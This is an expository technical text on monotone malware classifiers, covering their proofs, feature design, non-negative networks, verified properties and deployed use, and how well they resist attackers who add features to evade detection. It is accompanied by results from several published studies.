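A detector is monotone if raising features never lowers its score g. In symbols, g(x) ≤ g(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i. Suppose the detector flags a program when g reaches a threshold τ. Additions then cannot hide malware that it already detects:

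1. The detector flags the original malware, so g(x) ≥ τ.
2. The attacker's alterations only raise features, so xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i.
3. Since g is monotone, g(x′) ≥ g(x) ≥ τ, and the detector flags the altered malware too.

The proof holds for any number of additions, even against a white-box attacker. Side-effect features do not change this as long as they are also additions. No vector in the allowed set scores lower than the original x, so the detection rate under the strongest add-only attack equals the rate on unaltered malware. The guarantee does not cover malware that the detector misses before any alteration.

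Setting the three negative weights of the six-API detector to 0 makes it monotone. A, B and C keep their weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the bias stays at −1:

| Program | Score with the original weights | Score with negative weights set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with A and B | 2.5, flagged | 2.5, flagged |
| The same malware with D, E and F added | −0.4, evades | 2.5, flagged |
| The same malware with A dropped and E added | −0.7, evades | 0.5, flagged |
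| Benign program with A, B, D, E and F | −0.4, passes | 2.5, flagged |

The benign program now causes a false alarm. It has the same feature vector as the malware with D, E and F added, so no detector that reads only these six features can tell the two apart. Any monotone detector that flags a program with only A and B must also flag these two. Raising the threshold above 2.5 would stop the false alarm, but the detector would also miss the original malware.

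The same conflict arises whenever a benign program has all the features of a piece of malware. Among Android apps, Herzog and colleagues report that this happens for 32% of malware when a detector uses 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string the feature extractor produces.

### Choosing features that attackers can only raise

The theorem needs features that the attacker cannot lower, and most existing detectors also use others. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the 0/1 features of an earlier Windows malware detector and sorted them by how easily an attacker can change them without breaking the malware:

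- If an attacker cannot easily change a feature in either direction, the detector can use it.
- If an attacker can easily switch a feature on but not off, as with imports, the detector can use it as it is.
- If an attacker can easily switch a feature off but not on, as with a trusted company's digital signature, the detector can use it with its values reversed, so that 1 means "not signed".
- If an attacker can easily set a feature to either value, the detector has to do without it.

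Incer and colleagues kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories. The five they dropped include the IP addresses a program contacts, the metadata in its header and the sequences of Windows API calls it makes. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

Incer and colleagues kept several categories of features only after redesigning them. An attacker can replace an import listed in the file with one that the program loads while running, which switches one feature off and another on. The researchers therefore merged the two into a single feature. They also merged the features for different packers, because an attacker can easily swap one packer for another. They replaced each count of file operations with yes/no features for whether the count is at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

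Their detector consists of boosted decision trees, many small trees whose outputs add up to a score, and the training software keeps the total monotone. The data came from VirusTotal and covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. They also tried a combined detector that raises the alarm if either the ordinary or the monotone detector does. Averaged over the five dates, the results were:

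| Detector | Malware detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotone, reduced features | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Either of the two | 75.2% | 1.0% |

The first two differ by about 13 percentage points, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security. Monotonicity may not account for the whole difference, because the monotone detector also had only half as many features. They did not train an ordinary detector on the reduced features, which would have separated the two effects.

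Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much malware has been altered to evade detection. If every altered sample evaded the ordinary detector, the monotone one would catch more malware overall once altered samples exceeded about 17% of the total.

The combined detector largely avoids this choice. To keep false alarms at 1%, Incer and colleagues gave its monotone part a stricter threshold. At that threshold, the monotone part caught 56% of malware on average, and adding features cannot reduce this share. The other 19 percentage points come from the ordinary detector, which an attacker can still evade.

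The guarantee depends on the judgement that certain features are hard to lower. Incer and colleagues assume that malware authors who use a packer have a reason to keep using it, but an attacker who can do without one can switch off the feature that records packing. That feature was the second most frequently used in the monotone trees trained for one of the dates.

Monotonicity also does not help detect new kinds of malware. The monotone detector trained on scans up to March 2013 caught 57% of the malware that immediately followed, but only 44% of the malware from June 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's performance declined similarly, so both need regular retraining.

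### Networks without negative weights

A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Training under this constraint works better than deleting negative weights afterwards, because the remaining weights and the bias can adapt. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain that features typical of benign programs still help set the bias during training, which determines how much evidence of malware the detector needs to flag a program. After training, those features do not affect the score.

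A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Raising an input then can't lower any layer's output or the final score. To keep the weights non-negative, Fleshman and colleagues set every negative weight to 0 after each training step, just as PGD clips pixels to their allowed range.

Fleshman and colleagues tested detectors trained on 2 million Windows files, including MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. A white-box attacker could add any number of bytes to an unused part of the file. They report that non-negative weights reduced evasion to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam. For comparison, they cite results for Sec-SVM, the Android detector that limits the size of its weights but allows negative ones. Its detection rate fell from 95% to 60% under a white-box add-only attack.

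The non-negative weight constraint has to cover the whole network. If an earlier layer has negative weights, adding a feature can lower the inputs to the last layer, even if those inputs never go below zero. Fleshman and colleagues write that a non-negative final layer with non-negative inputs is enough, although their own software constrained every layer. Herzog and colleagues tested an Android network with non-negative weights in its output layer only, and a white-box attack evaded it 100% of the time. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which describes a detector based on how a program's functions call each other, reports full robustness to added code only when both parts of its network have non-negative weights.

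*Mal2GCN* also cites later studies that found the non-negative version of MalConv vulnerable to appended bytes. The theorem does not apply directly to that network's input. MalConv fills the space after the end of a file with a special padding value, so an appended byte replaces padding instead of raising a feature.

For 0/1 features, a detector whose score cannot fall when features are added exactly matches the add-only constraint, because the attacker can only change 0s to 1s. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) describes how an add-only attacker exploits a rule of the form "A and B and not C means malware". The attacker adds C, and the rule no longer applies. A network with non-negative weights cannot learn such a rule.

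Kouzemtchenko retrained the DREBIN network of Grosse and colleagues in this way and repeated their attack:

| | Ordinary weights | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malware misclassified after additions | 96.7% | 0% |
| Malware missed without an attack | 6.29% | 6.29% |
| Benign apps wrongly flagged | 0.21% | 0.75% |

The constrained network missed no more malware than the ordinary one, but it raised about three and a half times as many false alarms. Kouzemtchenko tried to recover the lost accuracy by penalising negative weights instead of banning them. The best network trained this way did worse than the strictly non-negative one on every measure, possibly because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one.

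Defensive distillation had failed for images, and it failed here too. It blocked the attack at first by hiding the gradients the attack followed, but 95.3% of the altered samples that Kouzemtchenko had made against the undefended network also fooled a distilled one. By contrast, the non-negative network's 0% holds for any method of choosing additions.

#### Limited benefit for images

Non-negative weights help much less with images, because an attacker can darken pixels as well as brighten them. In a two-class demonstration by Fleshman and colleagues, an attack made an ordinary network classify a handwritten 1 as a 0 by adding a faint ring. Against a non-negative network that treated "1" as the positive class, the attack had to erase parts of the digit instead.

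With more than two classes, requiring non-negative weights may not by itself restrict the classifier. Softmax, the usual final step, computes probabilities from only the differences between class scores. If a feature has weights of −1 and 2 for two classes, adding 1 to both gives 0 and 3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fleshman and colleagues therefore used a separate yes/no output for each class. This gave some protection against attacks that aim for a confident wrong answer, but no guarantee like the one for software.

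### Judging a program while it runs

An antivirus product that monitors a running program has to classify it before it finishes. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) uses a monotone score to do this. The log of the program's actions only gets longer, so the score cannot fall. Once the score crosses the detection threshold, it stays above, and a program whose full log is classified as benign never triggers an alarm while it runs.

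Their original detector, developed at the security company Kaspersky, searched the log for patterns of events and arguments such as file names. It combined the patterns' features by taking minimums, maximums and averages. A new pattern can lower a minimum or an average but not a maximum, so the monotone version uses only maximums. It also replaces the weights of several layers with their absolute values, and defines patterns so that new log lines can only extend existing patterns or create new ones.

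The experiments used 2.9 million logs for training and 1.2 million for testing. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen piece of malware scores higher than a randomly chosen benign program. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Use | Ordinary network | Best monotone network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 0.999998 | 0.993811 |
| Highest score at any point while the program runs | 0.511 | 0.993811 |

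On complete logs, the ordinary network puts about 2 pairs in a million in the wrong order, and the monotone network about 6,200. In real time, the ordinary network does little better than guessing, because most programs look suspicious at some point before benign evidence arrives. That result comes from only 1,000 logs, and the ordinary network was not trained to judge incomplete logs. Chistyakov and colleagues argue that there is no simple way to do such training, because a malicious program may behave innocently for a long time, which leaves its early log with no correct label.

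A monotone score also makes alarms easier to interpret. On one ransomware log, the score rose as the program encrypted more files and crossed the threshold after about 350 events, when stopping the program would have saved the remaining files.

### Checking the rule with a verifier

Non-negative weights make a model monotone by construction, but they also exclude some monotone functions that a less restricted model could learn. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, instead train a more flexible classifier and check the property itself. Their classifier is a set of logical rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Training repeats four steps:

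1. A verifier searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks the property.
2. If it finds none, the property holds for every input and training ends.
3. If it finds a pair, the algorithm turns it into a constraint on the numbers that the rules add.
4. The classifier trains for another round under this constraint.

One example is a detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run several background tasks called web workers, so the score should not fall as the number of workers rises. The verifier finds that a site with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three. The next round of training corrects this.

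Chen and colleagues call such a property global because it covers every possible input. A norm-bound certificate is local, so researchers check it for particular inputs and report the share that pass. That share can change when attackers produce programs unlike those in the test set, but a global property still holds.

Monotonicity is one of five properties that they define. Another, stability, covers features that the attacker can set to any value, the kind that Incer and colleagues had to drop. It requires that changing such a feature alone never moves the score by more than a constant c. If the detector flags scores of 0 or more, an input with a score of at least c then stays flagged whatever the attacker does to that feature. A third requires that if the classifier considers an input malicious with high confidence, for example 98%, changes to low-cost features never make it classify that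 input as benign.

The price of changing a feature can determine which way the score is allowed to move. On Twitter, an account with many followers costs more to buy than one with few, so the spam score may fall as followers increase but must not rise. A spammer who wants to look less suspicious then has to pay for followers. A classifier for Twitter spam accounts that satisfied all five properties had a true positive rate 5.4% lower than that of ordinary boosted trees, and a false positive rate 0.1% higher.

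### Use in a commercial antivirus product

Microsoft added monotone logistic regression models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. It later used three such models, covering different kinds of attack. Microsoft says the monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, but catch some that the ordinary models miss because of benign-looking features. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocked malware that no other model blocked.

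The monotone models run alongside the ordinary ones, as in the combined detector of Incer and colleagues, but a further model merges their results. If any one detector's alarm is enough to flag a program, adding features cannot undo an alarm from the monotone detector. A model that weighs the results against each other preserves this guarantee only if a drop in the ordinary detectors' scores cannot cancel that alarm.

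Microsoft's main example is malware with a valid digital signature, such as the ransomware LockerGoga. Attackers often obtain the certificates for such malware by impersonating registered businesses. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates altogether, while Incer and colleagues treat the absence of a trusted signature as evidence of malware and assume that attackers cannot obtain one. They trust only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones, so a newly obtained certificate would not count in a program's favour, but one stolen from a trusted company would.

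### When the attacker can lower the features

A monotone classifier gives no guarantee if the attacker can lower some of its features. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) therefore state their theorem for programs rather than feature vectors. The theorem requires a feature mapping whose values never fall under the attacker's transformations and a classifier whose score never falls when the features rise.

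They compared two feature sets. One has 40 features, such as the number of sections in a file, that they chose because an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce them. The other is EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features of Windows programs. EMBER includes histograms, whose shares fall when an attacker adds other content. For each model, they ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. In the table, robustness is the share of samples for which all eight attacks failed.

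| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone network was less robust than the ordinary one by 21 samples out of 200. Requiring that the score never fall when a feature increases does not help when attackers can decrease features, because each decrease then lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. The two sets of trees differ by only three samples, too few to rank them.

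On the 40 chosen features, making the network monotone lowered its AUC by 21 points, yet the ordinary network also withstood all eight attacks. Choosing these features was enough to stop those attacks. The monotone network comes with a proof that covers other attacks, provided they cannot lower the 40 features either.

#### Learning features that cannot fall

Choosing features by hand requires an expert, so Gimenez and colleagues also learn them from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the function CreateFile with an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the sum of the counts is a safe feature but neither count is safe on its own. If a program calls CreateFile three times and the attacker replaces two of those calls, the counts go from (3, 0) to (1, 2) and the total stays at 3.

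Their system, ERDALT, puts a linear layer L in front of a monotone network and trains the two together. For every change δ that a known transformation causes in the feature vector, training pushes L towards L(δ) ≥ 0. Suppose L satisfies this for all transformations available to the attacker. A series of them changes the vector by δ₁ + … + δₖ, and because L is linear,

L(x + δ₁ + … + δₖ) = L(x) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₖ) ≥ L(x)

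The input to the monotone network therefore cannot fall, so the score cannot fall either. The proof requires the training data to include every change the attacker can cause. If the examples are incomplete, Gimenez and colleagues claim only empirical robustness.

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes on EMBER:

| Linear layer | Monotone network | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
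| no | no | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| no | yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| yes | no | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| yes | yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Monotonicity reduced robustness on the raw features and increased it on the learned ones, as the theorem would suggest.

Gimenez and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They deleted every feature that any of their 1,033 example attacks had lowered, then trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. It reached an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack succeeded. However, the forest is not monotone, so its resistance was shown only for the attacks they tried, all of which came from one software package.

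### Whether every robust detector is monotone

Gimenez and colleagues also claim a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. Herzog and colleagues cite this as proof that monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient for robustness to additions. The claim holds for the detector's yes/no decision but not for its score.

By their definition, a detector is robust if no available transformation turns a "malicious" decision into a "benign" one. If malicious is coded as 1 and benign as 0, those transformations never lower a robust detector's decision. The decision is therefore monotone and can itself serve as the single transformed feature.

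Their proof assumes something stronger, namely that the score never falls either. A detector with two features, A and F, is enough to show the difference. It starts at −1, adds 2 for A, subtracts 0.5 for F, and flags a total of 0 or more:

| Features present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | benign |
| F | −1.5 | benign |
| A | 1 | malicious |
| A and F | 0.5 | malicious |

Adding F to malware that has A lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, but the detector still flags it. No addition can change the decision from malicious to benign, so the detector is robust even though its score is not monotone.

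The detector's robustness depends on its threshold. If the defender raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the detector still flags A alone, but adding F now evades detection. A monotone score is robust at every threshold. Benign evidence can lower a robust detector's score for a flagged program, which may help analysts decide what to examine first, but it can never bring the score below the threshold, so the false alarm in the six-API example remains.

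### MalSets and max pooling

Non-negative weights severely restrict a neural network. MalSets, a detector by Herzog and colleagues, applies them only to its last layer. It treats an Android app as a set of strings, one for each feature, such as a permission or an API call.

An ordinary network's first layer adds up a list of weights for each feature that the app has. In a sum, added features can cancel out malicious ones. If a malicious feature contributes 3 to some internal value and each of two added features contributes −2, the total falls from 3 to −1. MalSets takes the maximum instead, which stays at 3. For an app with the set of strings S, the internal value j is

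rⱼ(S) = max over s in S of φⱼ(s)

where φ is a neural network that processes each string on its own. If the attacker adds a set of strings o, then

rⱼ(S ∪ o) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(o)) ≥ rⱼ(S)

Adding features can't lower any internal value, whatever weights φ has. The final layer, or head, computes the score as a weighted sum of these values with non-negative weights, so the score can't fall either. This guarantee requires both max pooling and non-negative weights in the head. If the head is unrestricted, an attacker can still evade the detector by raising the internal values that the head treats as benign.

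MalSets also has an open vocabulary. It uses a general-purpose text encoder to turn any string into a list of numbers, so a string that was absent from training can still count as evidence. Most detectors use a fixed list of features chosen during training and ignore all others. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period had not appeared in the training year.

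#### Results on 224,965 apps

The apps came from Google Play between 2021 and 2024, and about one in ten was malware. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month with 400 newly labelled ones. They report results for the last 30 months. They tested five attackers, from one who picks pieces of benign code at random to one who uses the white-box attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. Each attacker could add up to 100 pieces to an app.

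The table gives each detector's F1 score without an attack and its evasion rate under the white-box attack. F1 is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

| Detector | F1 without an attack | White-box evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Grosse and colleagues | 37.5 | 100% |
| Same network, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% |
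| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| Max pooling and open vocabulary, unrestricted head | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the theorem, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The F1 scores are better evidence of whether the detectors are useful. MalSets scored 14.5 points higher than monotone boosted trees and about the same as ordinary boosted trees, but 9.7 points lower than a version of MalSets with an unrestricted head.

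The monotone head reduced MalSets' F1 by 20.2% in relative terms. The relative drop was 37.2% for boosted trees, 64.9% for the network of Grosse and colleagues, and 22.8% for a linear detector. MalSets thus loses nearly as large a share of its F1 as the linear detector, and its lead over that detector comes mostly from starting with a stronger model.

Max pooling contributed more to this result than the open vocabulary did. The other detectors in the table used only 10,000 fixed features. When Herzog and colleagues gave a max-pooled monotone model 100,000 fixed features, it reached an F1 of 40.5, slightly higher than MalSets. Monotone boosted trees with the same features reached only 28.2. However, MalSets had more reliable confidence estimates than the fixed-vocabulary model.

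The guarantee's benefit also depends on how the defender retrains. Under the white-box attack, the version with an unrestricted head fell to an F1 of 2.3 if the altered apps never entered its training data. If analysts could label some of them each month, its F1 recovered to 36.7, though 24.5% of detected malware still evaded it. Attackers who also tried to keep their apps from being chosen for labelling reduced its F1 to 30.3. MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout, so its advantage under attack is small if the defender regularly finds and labels altered malware but very large otherwise.

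#### Limits of the guarantee

Herzog and colleagues exclude attackers who remove or disguise features, though they accept that such attacks are feasible. An attacker who encrypts a revealing string or rewrites the code that produces it can lower the maximum, and the theorem no longer applies.

They also simulated the altered apps for this experiment instead of building them. They used a collection of 33,280 pieces of code with precomputed effects on the features, and added those features to each app's set. If building the app only adds strings, the guarantee for MalSets holds whichever strings are added. The evasion rates of the other detectors are less certain, because they depend on each piece of code having exactly the recorded effect in every app.

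An attacker can also target a monotonic detector through its training data. The attacker could add features typical of malware to harmless apps and get those apps into the training set labelled "benign". The detector might then learn to give those features less weight, and malware that relies on them could evade detection unaltered.
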